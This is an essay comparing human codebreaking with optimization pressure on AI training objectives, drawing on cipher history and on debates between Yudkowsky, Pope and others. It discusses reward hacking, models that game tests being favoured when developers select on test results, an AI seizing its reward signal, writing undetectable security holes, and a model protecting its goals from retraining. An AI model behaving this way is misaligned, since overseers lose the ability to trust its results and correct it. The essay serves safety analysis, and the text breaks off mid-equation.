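# Human codebreakers and optimization pressure on AI objectives: where the comparison holds and where it fails

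## The argument from broken ciphers and the terms it uses

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone who has a secret, called the key, can read it. For centuries, people have broken ciphers that their inventors thought unreadable without the key. Some writers on artificial intelligence take a warning from this history. Developers train an AI system to improve a measurable score, often with only an informal argument that a high score will bring the behaviour they want. If something in the training or the finished system searches for gaps in that argument the way a codebreaker searches for flaws in a cipher, the argument will probably fail. Whether anything does search this way is disputed. The force at issue is usually called optimization pressure, which means systematic selection for whatever scores well, whether or not anyone intends the result.

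### Ciphers, keys and breaks

Cryptographers call the readable message the plaintext and the scrambled version the ciphertext. *Cryptography Lecture 1* (University of Ottawa, 2026) describes one of the simplest ciphers with a key, which shifts every letter by the same secret number of places (the key). There are only 26 possible shifts, so an eavesdropper can try them all and keep the one that yields English. A secure cipher therefore needs a great many keys, but a cipher with many keys can still be insecure.

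A cryptanalyst, or codebreaker, studies a cipher in order to defeat it without having the key. NIST, the American standards agency, defines cryptanalysis in much the same way. An attack counts as a break if it defeats the cipher with less work than the designers claimed was needed, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Bruce Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* gives the example of a cipher that should take 2^128 encryptions to defeat by trying every key. An attack that needs 2^110 is a break. That is about 260,000 times less work than trying every key but still far too much to be practical. Even so, the attack is evidence that the cipher is weaker than its designers claimed.

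The repeated-key XOR cipher shows how a plausible design falls. XOR, written ⊕, compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A computer stores the letter A as 01000001. XOR that with a key byte, say 01001011, and the result is 00001010; XOR the result with the same key byte and the A comes back. To encrypt a whole file, a programmer picks a key of L bytes and repeats it until the file ends:

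C_i = P_i ⊕ K_(i mod L)

Here P_i is the i-th byte of plaintext, C_i the matching byte of ciphertext, and K the key. The output looks like noise, and a twenty-byte key has 2^160 possible values, too many for any computer to try. Many people found this convincing. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, complained that many software vendors sold the cipher as almost as secure as DES, then the US government's standard cipher. He added that the National Security Agency had let the American digital cellular industry use it for voice privacy with a twenty-byte key.

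The attack never tries the keys. The cryptanalyst lays the ciphertext against a copy of itself, shifted along by d bytes, and counts how often the two agree. If d is a multiple of L, the two bytes in each pair have met the same key byte, so they agree exactly when the plaintext bytes underneath agree, and in English text that happens slightly more than 6 per cent of the time. For other values of d the rate is under 0.4 per cent, about what chance would give among 256 possible bytes. The smallest d with a high count is the key length. The cryptanalyst then XORs the ciphertext with itself shifted by L, and because any byte XORed with itself is zero, the key drops out:

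C_i ⊕ C_(i+L) = P_i ⊕ P_(i+L)

The remaining text is English combined with English. Schneier puts the real information in English at about 1.3 bits for each eight-bit byte, which leaves enough redundancy for a computer to recover a unique message in a few seconds. The programmer was right about the number of keys, but an attacker doesn't need to try them all.

Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, made the same mistake, though he had put more thought into his cipher. *Beware of Snake Oil* (Zimmermann, 1991) describes a scheme he devised as a student in the early 1970s, which added a stream of pseudorandom numbers (numbers that look random but come from a formula) to the plaintext. He wanted to defeat frequency analysis, which exploits the fact that some letters are much more common than others, by hiding those differences. He believed that even the best-equipped intelligence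 agency could not read the result. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. He had defended his cipher against the attack he knew about, and he could not have spotted its weakness from the output because, as he remarks, ciphertext from a weak algorithm looks as good as ciphertext from a strong one.

### Objectives, training and trained models

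The AI counterpart of the cipher is the objective, which is either a loss that training lowers or a reward that training raises. The objective stands in for what the designers want, which they can seldom write as a formula. The designers of a chatbot may want true and helpful answers, but they can compute only how highly people rated a sample of answers, or how highly a reward model (a second model that learns to predict human judgements) predicts people would rate new ones. An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the objective but fails at what the designers wanted, such as a false answer that raters find persuasive. A system trained or tested on a score is reward hacking when it learns or uses exploits.

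Gradient descent fits a neural network to an objective. A network is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a batch of examples, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L the list of slopes (one for each parameter) and η a small step size. Training repeats this step many times. The rule uses only the loss and its slopes at the current parameters, and has no term for what the designers meant.

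Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Researchers call the model a policy because they treat it as a rule π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The aim is to raise the expected reward. In current practice, RL still changes a large policy's parameters by gradient steps. Unlike training on examples collected in advance, RL uses attempts that the policy itself generates, so it can strengthen an exploit only after the policy has tried it.

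A trained model is the network with its final parameters, which people can run on new tasks without changing it further. A large language model takes in text and produces text, which may include a description of how somebody will score its work, or a plan of several steps. That makes the model a different sort of object from the training procedure that produced it.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument from broken ciphers runs as follows.

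1. Ciphers that their designers defended only by informal reasoning usually fell.
2. They fell because skilled and persistent people searched for flaws and found ones that the designers had not imagined.
3. AI objectives will meet search that is comparable in the relevant respects.
4. Therefore developers should expect objectives with only an informal defence to fail as well.

Premise 1 rests mostly on the testimony of practitioners. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, reported seeing about two new amateur designs a week and thought it unlikely that any of them was secure. He observed that anyone can make a cipher that he cannot break himself. He also granted that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers, so "usually" is the right word, though it is not a measured rate. Designers also did not always learn that a method had been broken. The repeated-key XOR cipher is a computer version of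 the much older Vigenère cipher. According to O'Reilly's *The Vigenère Cipher*, a textbook chapter, many people thought the Vigenère cipher secure well into the twentieth century, although Babbage and Kasiski had shown how to attack it in the nineteenth.

An anecdote that comes close to an experiment supports premise 2. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on using his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, broke the repaired version in two days, and then broke a third version. The fourth survived the forty hours of analysis that the contract paid for. The client was delighted, but Schneier thought he was in a way worse off than before, because a short review would now miss the cipher's flaws. The verdict on each version depended on how much skilled search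 it was subjected to.

In the same article, Schneier says that most good cryptographic systems became good by being broken and repaired in public over a long time. He was confident in RSA, a widely used cipher, because analysts had examined it for twenty years. So "defended only by informal reasoning" has to mean that a design has neither a mathematical argument nor a long record of failed attacks behind it, and the conclusion applies only to AI objectives that lack both.

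This report tests premise 3. Someone could accept everything above about ciphers and still deny that an AI objective ever faces anything like Schneier's firm.

### How Yudkowsky and Pace draw the parallel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for the parallel in an essay on the frame of mind that AI safety work requires. He draws on the security mindset from computer security, the habit of asking how a design could fail and removing the assumptions its safety depends on. A programmer who relies on repeated-key XOR, he argues, imagines an opponent who looks at some random-seeming bits and gives up. He thinks people who propose objectives for advanced AI make the same mistake by imagining the system doing the pleasant thing they had in mind and never seriously searching for something else that would score higher.

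Two of his cases illustrate this. The first is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter supposed that the programmers would train the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. In the second case, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI that aimed to improve its compression of sensory data would take up science and art. Yudkowsky replied that it could do far better by building devices that emit long runs of zeros or ones in encrypted form and then reveal the key. The data would look incompressible until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing.

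Both cases show that a bad maximum exists, just as a flaw existed in Zimmermann's cipher before anyone wrote the homework exercise, but they don't show that a real training process would reach it. Premise 3 needs a searcher, and these examples assume one. AIXI reaches the maximum because Hutter defined it to weigh every available course of action, which no physical computer can do.

Yudkowsky grants that the parallel is inexact. Computer security presumes an intelligent opponent, and an AI would not be one if its makers built it well. He calls this a large "if", and argues that building it well takes a similar kind of scrutiny, because the makers must ask whether some clever and unexpected route gives the system more of what it optimizes. He wants designers never to build a hostile system, rather than rely on outwitting one for safety.

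Engineers normally make something useful and then patch faults as they appear. Ben Pace (2019) argues in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that this stops working once a system faces optimization much stronger than its designers can apply, since by the time the owner of a government computer notices an intruder, the intruder is already inside. He is responding to AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that only incompetent designers would lack a way to add new terms to an objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. Pace thinks this remark assumes that nothing powerful will exploit the gap before the designers fix it.

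Pace gives differing accounts of who would exploit it. He quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, on how machine learning tries many policies and refines those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence would also perform well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. In this account, the training process does the selecting and has no motives. Pace also imagines a badly built bridge that seeks out its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits for its chance to collapse. Here the finished system does the searching. His longest illustration is a prison whose inmates, once the staff can watch them in one office, dig their tunnel from another. Prisoners already want to get out, so the example assumes a motive and cannot help show that an AI system would have one. A commenter on the post similarly objects that a detector for dangerous systems would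 not face strong optimization against it from the start. In the commenter's view, such optimization would arise only after some chance failure, so developers need a very low rate of failure.

### Three candidates and four points of comparison

Three things could take the codebreaker's place: gradient descent as a training algorithm, the RL process in which a policy tries actions and receives scores, and a capable trained model. "Comparable in the relevant respects" also needs defining. A human codebreaker brings at least four things to a cipher, and we can check whether each candidate has a counterpart to them.

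| Point | What the codebreaker has | What to ask of a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Wants to defeat the cipher | Does it represent a flaw as something to find, or only respond to a score? |
| Search | Forms a guess, tests it, backtracks, tries another method | How does it come upon a flaw, and which flaws lie out of its reach? |
| Feedback | Sees readable text appear, or fail to appear | What does it receive when it is close to a flaw, and how often? |
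| Stakes | May need only one success to expose a secret | What does one exploit cost, and can anyone repair the damage? |

The entry on stakes sets a strict standard. The University of Ottawa lecture treats a cipher as insecure if an attacker can break it once in a hundred attempts, because the broken message might be the one that matters. It is far from obvious whether a chatbot that finds an exploit in one conversation out of a hundred has failed in the same sense.

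An answer for one candidate may not hold for another, and motive is an example. The update rule of gradient descent contains a loss, some slopes and a step size, and nobody thinks it wants to find a flaw. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to the whole comparison because, he argues, training contains no adversary, while Yudkowsky holds that strong optimization causes the trouble with or without one. But even if Pope is right about the training algorithm, that does not settle what the trained model will do. A motivated attacker is an agent that represents a flaw as something to find and plans how to find it. A process with no motives can produce such an agent, as natural selection produced human codebreakers. Pace credits a group led by Evan Hubinger with posing this as a research question: when a learned algorithm itself optimizes, how does its objective relate to the loss that produced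 it?

The candidates rank differently on feedback. Gradient descent receives a slope for every parameter at every step, which is more guidance than any codebreaker gets from a ciphertext. A policy under RL may receive only a single number at the end of a long attempt. A deployed model may receive no score at all, and its parameters do not change. A writer who credits "the AI" with both the detailed feedback of gradient descent and the trained model's capacity to plan may be describing a codebreaker that does not exist.

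The candidates are not independent of one another either. If RL rewards a model for exploits often enough, the model may learn a general tendency to search for them, which it would carry into tasks outside training.

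## Whether an attacker needs a motive

A human codebreaker wants to defeat the cipher, but gradient descent has no motive. How much this weakens the comparison depends on what the motive contributes. If it only keeps the codebreaker searching, a process that searches without a motive could do the same harm. If it also leads the codebreaker to change methods whenever the designer repairs the cipher, a process without one could be much less dangerous.

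### Selection, apparent aims and motives

"Optimization" covers quite different processes. The simplest is selection without an aim, in which some variants survive, others disappear, and nothing in the process represents the result. Mice whose coats match the ground escape hawks more often and leave more young, so after enough generations most of the mice match the ground without any planning. Gradient descent is selection of this kind, applied to small changes in a model's parameters.

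Selection can also produce behaviour that looks deliberate. Bacteria often evolve resistance to an antibiotic, and if doctors switch drugs, the bacteria may evolve resistance to the new one too. Someone who assumed that the bacteria were trying to defeat medicine would predict much of this correctly, but would be wrong to expect them to prepare for drugs they have not yet encountered. Resisting a drug gives bacteria no advantage until the drug is present, so they can be resistant in advance only by luck.

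A motivated attacker prepares. A codebreaker who hears that a bank will change ciphers next year can start studying the new cipher today. She has a sort of flaw in mind that she hopes to find, which guides her work through months without success.

An attacker need not be hostile to anyone. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a forum post defending the comparison with computer security, gives the example of a tabletop role-playing game. The game master has invented the rules and planned epic battles, but the players discover that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion into an explosive that kills every enemy. The post treats this as a case with no adversary. The players had nothing against the game master, but they wanted to win and planned how to do it. The example therefore shows that malice is unnecessary, but not that a process with no goals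 would have found the recipe.

### Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, Yudkowsky argued that an attacker doesn't need a motive. Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. Amber objects that programmers already have to prevent crashes, which are also unexpected.

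Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is then

10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300

Finding a bad input by trying a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2300 / 10^9 = 10^2291 seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The program is therefore safe from accidents, but an intelligent adversary who understands it may still find a bad input.

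Amber takes this to mean that the programmer faces somebody cleverer. Coral says that is almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." She thinks any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes is dangerous if its selection correlates with the flaw. The calculation above holds only while inputs arrive independently of whether they are bad.

Coral's example still has an intelligent person behind the selection, but it is easy to construct one that doesn't. Suppose each input is written as a 2,400-digit number, and the program misbehaves whenever the first 2,300 digits match a certain sequence. The last 100 digits can be anything, which gives 10^100 bad inputs, as before. Suppose also that the program returns a score equal to the number of those 2,300 digits that are correct. A loop with no motive and no information about what the program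 is for can then find a bad input by changing one digit at a time and keeping any change that raises the score. It needs at most ten tries per digit, or 23,000 in total, which take 23 microseconds at a billion tries a second.

If the score instead stays at zero until all 2,300 digits are right, the same loop becomes useless, because every wrong guess gets the same score. A person who could read the program's code might still find a bad input on the first try by noticing the line that makes the comparison. So Coral is right about cases where the score rises on the way to the flaw, and a motive adds nothing there. When the score is flat, finding the flaw takes some understanding of the program, and usually a reason to study it. Her example doesn't show which of these cases an AI objective resembles.

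### Removing assumptions instead of outwitting opponents

Yudkowsky also makes the attacker's motive matter less by describing the security mindset without mentioning attackers. Security engineers often describe it differently. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, tells engineers to imagine an "intelligent and malicious adversary" inside the system who constantly tries new ways to subvert it. Yudkowsky's character Coral calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". She thinks it is necessary but easier than the other half of the skill, which is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

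Her main example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. The computer can still recover the passwords, so the design is safe only if nobody tricks it into doing so. Adding more hidden keys helps very little, because an intruder who has read the first two can probably read the whole disk. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the results. A thief who copies the file cannot log in with it, so the programmer no longer has to assume that the file will stay secret.

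The dialogue also uses a real case from a security blog. Companies used to send automated email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Someone registered the domain and received whatever came back, including bounced messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies had assumed that replies went nowhere, and their own mail systems sent him the data without his having to break into anything.

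Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to AI. Someone had told him that an AI running overnight was unlikely to improve itself quickly enough to be dangerous. He answered that designers should not have to guess. They should build the system to suspend itself once it has improved by more than a fixed amount, until a programmer has checked it. They should also allow it only methods an operator has approved, instead of trusting the operator to spot a bad one in time.

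This is good advice whether or not anything in the system has a motive, just as a fuse is worth fitting in a house that nobody wants to burn down. But it gives little support to premise 3 of the argument from broken ciphers, that AI objectives will meet search comparable to a codebreaker's. A precaution can be worth taking even when failure is unlikely. The conclusion of that argument is that failure is likely, and supporting it requires evidence about what does the searching.

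### What the formal definition of security covers

Modern cryptography seems to support Yudkowsky's view, because its definitions of security don't mention the attacker's motive. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali began this line of definitions in the early 1980s. A standard version today is a game called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, in which a challenger who holds the key plays against an algorithm A.

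1. The challenger picks a random key of n bits.
2. A submits any messages it likes and receives their encryptions.
3. A submits two different messages of the same length, m_0 and m_1.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose b, which is 0 or 1, and returns an encryption of m_b.
5. A may request more encryptions, and then outputs a guess b′.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how far A departs from that:

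Adv(A) = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|

The cipher is secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient algorithm A. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means that, for every constant c, the advantage stays below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

If the cipher is repeated-key XOR, a program of a few lines can play A and win this game immediately. A requests the encryption of a long message of zero bytes. XORing the key with zeros leaves it unchanged, so the reply is the key, repeated. A then XORs the key with the ciphertext from step 4 to recover m_b, and names b correctly every time. Its advantage is 1/2, the largest possible.

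The definition applies regardless of why A makes its requests. "Every efficient algorithm" includes a codebreaker's best attack, blind guessing and gradient descent, as long as each runs in reasonable time. If somebody could prove a comparable result for an AI objective, that no efficient algorithm can find an exploit, the proof would also cover the training process, whether or not it has a motive.

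A cipher or an objective can have a flaw that a particular search would never find. A cipher counts as insecure if even one efficient algorithm wins the security game, and that algorithm may work nothing like gradient descent. Similarly, an objective could contain an exploit that some other algorithm would find quickly but that training would never reach.

For ciphers, history fills this gap, since weak designs were usually broken. But the people who broke them were motivated, such as the analysts at Schneier's firm. There is little historical evidence of how flawed designs fare against a process that isn't looking for flaws. An advocate of the comparison can use the definition to argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone wants to find it. But applying the historical failure rate to a search without a motive requires separate evidence that the search is good enough.

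The game also has an exact winning condition, b′ = b, so two cryptographers who disagreed about whether repeated-key XOR is secure could settle the question by running the attack. AI objectives lack such a condition, a difference Pope emphasizes. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would learn to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and would find it rewarding. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system like this would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope also doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he rejects this objection because it assumes that a trained agent simply maximizes its reward function, which he thinks is false of realistic agents.

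A commenter in the forum thread *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* goes further, arguing that in computer security a potential failure counts only if someone can demonstrate it, and that almost none of the failures proposed for AI have met that test. The commenter makes exceptions for specification gaming (the use of exploits) and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but not what its designers meant, but says that even these had appeared only in toy systems. That last claim is out of date, since developers have now reported exploits by large commercial models. The commenter's standard is also more lenient than the one Schneier applied to his client's last cipher, which he distrusted although his firm had not broken it.

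### Pope's objection, premise by premise

Pope published his objection in 2023 in a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Its core is a short argument about adaptation.

1. Computer security is hard because intelligent opponents look for any flaw in a defence and exploit it.
2. These opponents adapt. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the kinds it misses.
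3. Training contains no such opponent. If developers use an alignment technique once, gradient descent does not respond by changing its inductive biases (its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others) so that the technique works less well next time.
4. Therefore a technique that gives an AI acceptable values 99 per cent of the time will go on doing so 99 per cent of the time, and that is very close to a full solution.

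Pope accepts that there are adversaries elsewhere, such as users who write prompts designed to make chatbots break their rules. But he says the pressure in that case comes from the users, and ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it misbehave. He also grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argues that while such an AI is only a possibility, it cannot interfere with the research that aims to prevent it.

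The first two premises describe computer security fairly. The third is true of the update rule, which doesn't change when a developer adopts a new technique, but not of the model's parameters, which respond to whatever the developer puts into the objective. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, the developer might add a penalty for length. Training would still raise the total score, and if the reward model also overrates a confident tone, the answers may become shorter and more confident. The problem would then have moved to something the penalty doesn't cover without anyone intending it, much as bacteria become resistant to a new drug.

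Pope could reasonably reply that his 99 per cent describes the whole recipe, penalty included, so it already accounts for how the parameters respond. That reply works if somebody measured the success rate after the last change to the recipe. A developer who patches the objective after every failure creates a new recipe each time, and the old figure doesn't necessarily apply to it.

### What a steady 99 per cent is worth

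Suppose premise 3 is entirely right and the rate never slips. Whether 99 per cent is close to a solution then depends partly on how many times developers rely on it. If a hundred training runs each succeed with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, with no adversary anywhere and no decline in the technique.

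Pope expects that developers could push a 99 per cent method close to 100 per cent by training several models and having them check one another. If three models vote and each independently has a 0.01 probability of being bad, the chance that bad ones form a majority is about 0.0003. But failures may have a common cause, such as a mistake in the data that all the runs share. In the extreme case, the runs succeed or fail together. All hundred runs then succeed 99 per cent of the time rather than 37, but the vote among three models goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same as a single model. Pope's remedy therefore works much better when failures are independent, although the hundred runs are then much less likely to all succeed. Coral's complaint about the seven keys also applies to the remedy, because extra checks add little if whatever defeats one of them defeats the rest.

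Developers also test the models they train and keep only those that pass, which can raise the share of models that game the test even though gradient descent has not changed. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 training runs (1 per cent), the model learns to game the test and always passes. The other 990 models attempt a hard task without gaming the test and pass one time in ten, so 99 of them pass. The developer keeps 109 models, and 10 of them, about 9 per cent, game the test.

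A cautious developer might add more tests. If the honest models pass each new test one time in ten, independently of earlier results, and the gaming models pass everything, then each new test cuts the expected number of honest models that have passed every test to a tenth and leaves the number of gaming models unchanged.

| Tests passed | Honest models left | Gaming models left | Share gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
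| None yet | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| One | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| Two | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Three | 0.99 | 10 | 91% |

Each test multiplies the odds that a surviving model is gaming by the ratio of the gaming models' pass rate to the honest models' pass rate, here ten to one. If honest models passed nine times in ten, a single test would raise the share of gaming models only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If gaming models failed more often than honest ones, their share would fall.

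These numbers are invented, and selection could not produce a model that games the test if no run had learned to. But the example shows that Pope's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. The technique can keep succeeding in 99 per cent of runs while the models that developers choose to deploy fail much more often. Nobody in the example wants a bad model, but the developer selects on test results, which favours models that game the test. Christiano's argument about policies that seek influence is similar, except that training does the selecting.

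### Whether the trained model "thinks back"

The best-developed reply to Pope came from a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where he posted his objection. The commenter proposed that software engineering differs from computer security in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope had treated users as the only intelligent adversaries, which the commenter found frustrating because the point of artificial intelligence is to put intelligence inside the system. If an alignment technique works only because the model isn't thinking about it, the commenter asked, why be confident that it will keep working once the model is?

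Pope answered that the laws governing the training process do not reason against the people designing an AI. He agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. He thought the real research problem was to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and that the field had made enormous progress on it, mostly by using models pretrained on large amounts of text. He cited work on the language model RoBERTa in which more pretraining made the model more likely to learn the linguistic rule, rather than a shortcut, from a small set of later examples.

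The commenter accepted that training dynamics are neutral, but saw training as a search through possible programs for one that does well on a given loss and set of examples. On this view, whether the resulting program is adversarial depends mostly on the loss and examples the developers choose. The commenter thought that most choices would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so developers need a security mindset when they choose, before any adversary exists. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, noted that Pope's claim about the laws of training differs from the claim that the minds those laws create do not think adversarially.

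Tyre's distinction is correct, and Pope had already conceded most of it. Pope and the first commenter still disagree about how easily training produces a system that thinks back. Pope expects this to be rare, partly because he thinks training a model on an objective almost never makes the model want to maximize it. His reasons concern trained models and need their own evidence.

Pope is right that a merely possible AI cannot interfere with research, but a partly trained model exists for most of a training run, and under RL later updates are based on its own attempts. If it became misaligned early and understood its situation, it could in principle act to protect its goals from further training. Pope doubts this because he considers the usual arguments for it unproven and sees few ways for such a model to influence its own training.

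Two small experiments bear on a simpler version of the worry. Some researchers had suggested that an imperfect search could give rise to "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in the search. A forum user called DaemonicSigil built a case in which gradient descent produced one, in a highly artificial problem with 16 dimensions. Ulisse Mini later raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, which is still tiny beside a real network. The results were very different and weakly suggested that more dimensions make such patterns rarer. The commenter in *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* counts this as evidence against the worry. The evidence is slight, and it concerns patterns much simpler than a language model that can reason about its own training.

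### Learning as the source of pressure

The forum post with the role-playing game is an attempt to defend Yudkowsky's position without relying on a misaligned mind. Its author thinks many readers are unconvinced by talk of forces that select for weird outcomes because they aren't told how the forces work. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* proposes a mechanism. On this account, the security cases all involve a learning system, whether or not it works against anyone.

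The post's argument is roughly that developers who train a powerful AI depend on assumptions about what it will and won't learn, much as cryptographers assume that no eavesdropper has the computing power to work out an RSA private key from the public one. A superintelligence is by definition a better learner than its makers, so if one of their assumptions is false, the system may learn this or something that follows from it. In that case the makers would be better off with a weaker learner, because they want the system to behave as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it to behave according to how things really are. The post calls this conflict adversarial even though nobody in it intends harm.

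The post's main evidence is an experiment on flour beetles by the biologist Michael J. Wade. Some biologists once believed that animals restrain their breeding for the good of the group. Wade created the conditions for this artificially by repeatedly selecting populations with few adults. According to a retelling quoted in the post, the adults began eating eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. Cannibalism was one way to produce the low adult numbers that Wade selected for.

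The post also quotes Wade's own summary, in which the results are more mixed. Some of the selected populations had higher rates of cannibalism than the controls, others developed more slowly, and others had lower average fecundity, which is probably about as close as beetles come to restrained breeding. Wade explained that there are many ways to achieve a low population size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection without a motive can satisfy a measure in ways the experimenter did not foresee, but weaker evidence that selection favours unwelcome ways over restrained breeding.

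A commenter raised a different objection, that the argument seems to treat false assumptions as harmful because the system can discover they are false. This is clearly true of some assumptions, such as the belief that an AI cannot escape from a sealed computer. But a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might know that an assumption was about to fail and do nothing, or even warn the humans. The author replied that the key assumptions are about the learning system itself, for example that a model trained only to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans.

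The reply deals with the reactor reasonably well. If developers assume that a model won't learn to plan, the model makes that assumption false by learning to plan, and a stronger learner is more likely to do so. The reply does not deal with the system that knows an assumption is false and does nothing. That knowledge affects behaviour only if the model has a goal it helps achieve or receives a higher score for acting on it. Training also pushes a model towards whatever scores well, which may be what the raters mistakenly believe rather than the truth.

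In the post's example, developers reward a superhuman AI programmer for programs that perform well and penalize any security holes they find. The system then writes a program with a hole they cannot detect and receives the highest possible reward. The post concludes that training has reinforced the writing of undetectable holes. But the same program without the hole would have received the same reward, so the score does not generally favour the hole. It does so only where the hole helps the program score better, for instance because a missing safety check makes it run faster. Training then favours the faulty program over the sound one even if the system has no motive, provided that it writes such a program at all.

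## How gradient descent and codebreakers search for flaws

Training can favour a faulty program over a sound one only if it reaches the faulty one, which depends on how it searches. A codebreaker usually looks for a fact about the whole cipher that rules out most possible keys at once. Gradient descent only follows the local slope of the loss. The codebreaker's method can quickly find some flaws that gradient descent can almost never reach, while gradient descent is better at finding others.

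### The letter Enigma could not produce

German forces in the Second World War encrypted much of their radio traffic with an electrical machine called Enigma. When an operator pressed a letter, current passed through a series of wheels that scrambled the letters, and a lamp lit up to show the encrypted letter. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so pressing the same letter again usually gave a different result. The army's version had more than 10^20 possible settings.

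In 1926 the designers had added a reflector, which sent the current back through the same wheels along a different path. This scrambled each letter further and looked like an improvement, but it also meant that no letter could ever encrypt to itself. Write P for the scrambling on the way in, R for the reflector, and P^−1 for the way back, which undoes P. Reading from right to left, the whole machine is

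E = P^−1 R P

A letter x can come out as x only if the reflector, R, turns P(x) into itself. The reflector's wiring joined the letters in pairs, so R turned every letter into a different one, whatever the machine's setting.

Codebreakers combined this with a guess at a phrase in the message, perhaps from a weather report. They slid the guess along the ciphertext and rejected any position where a letter of the guess lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext. The table shows this for the guess WEATHER and the invented ciphertext KWERTOHAEXR.

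| Guess starts at | Ciphertext letters there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KWERTOH | Possible |
| 2 | WERTOHA | Impossible: W, E and T clash |
| 3 | ERTOHAE | Impossible: H clashes |
| 4 | RTOHAEX | Impossible: E clashes |
| 5 | TOHAEXR | Impossible: R clashes |

In a real message, each letter of the guess has about a 1 in 26 chance of a clash, so a seven-letter guess rules out only about a quarter of the wrong positions. A twenty-letter guess rules out more than half, since 1 − (25/26)^20 ≈ 0.54. But each rejection takes only a glance and holds for all 10^20 settings. The codebreakers reasoned from how the machine worked, so they didn't have to try a setting, see that it was slightly better than another, and move towards it.

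### What a step of gradient descent uses

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the usual update in full:

θ_(t+1) = (1 − λ_t) θ_t − η_t ∇_θ [ (1/B) Σ ℓ(y_i, f(x_i; θ_t)) ]

This is the rule θ − η∇L(θ) with some details added. The subscript t counts the steps, and the loss is an average over a batch of B examples. For each example x_i, f(x_i; θ_t) is the network's output, y_i is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. The factor λ_t shrinks the parameters slightly to keep them from growing too large. When each step uses a fresh random batch, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

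The gradient depends only on the loss at and immediately around θ_t. A loss with one parameter shows what this leaves out. Take

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ + 0.5

and start at θ = 1.5 with a step size of 0.05. The slope there is 7.8, so the first step goes to 1.5 − 0.05 × 7.8 = 1.11. Later steps are shorter and settle near 0.96, where the loss is 0.79. There is a much better value near −1.04, where the loss is 0.19. Anyone who sketched the curve would notice it, but gradient descent never computes anything on that side of the hill.

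For large networks, getting stuck in the wrong valley is often not the failure that matters. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) studied several simple tasks on which training fails or makes very slow progress, and they did not think false valleys were to blame. In their clearest case, the slope contained almost no information about the answer.

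### A secret parity of 128 bits

That case is a toy cipher. Someone secretly chooses some of the 128 positions in a string of bits. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise, a rule called a parity function. The chosen positions are the key, so there are 2^128 possible keys. An attacker sees random strings with their labels and has to work out the key.

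Let s_i be 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't. Then every example is an equation in the unknown bits:

y = s_1 x_1 ⊕ s_2 x_2 ⊕ … ⊕ s_128 x_128

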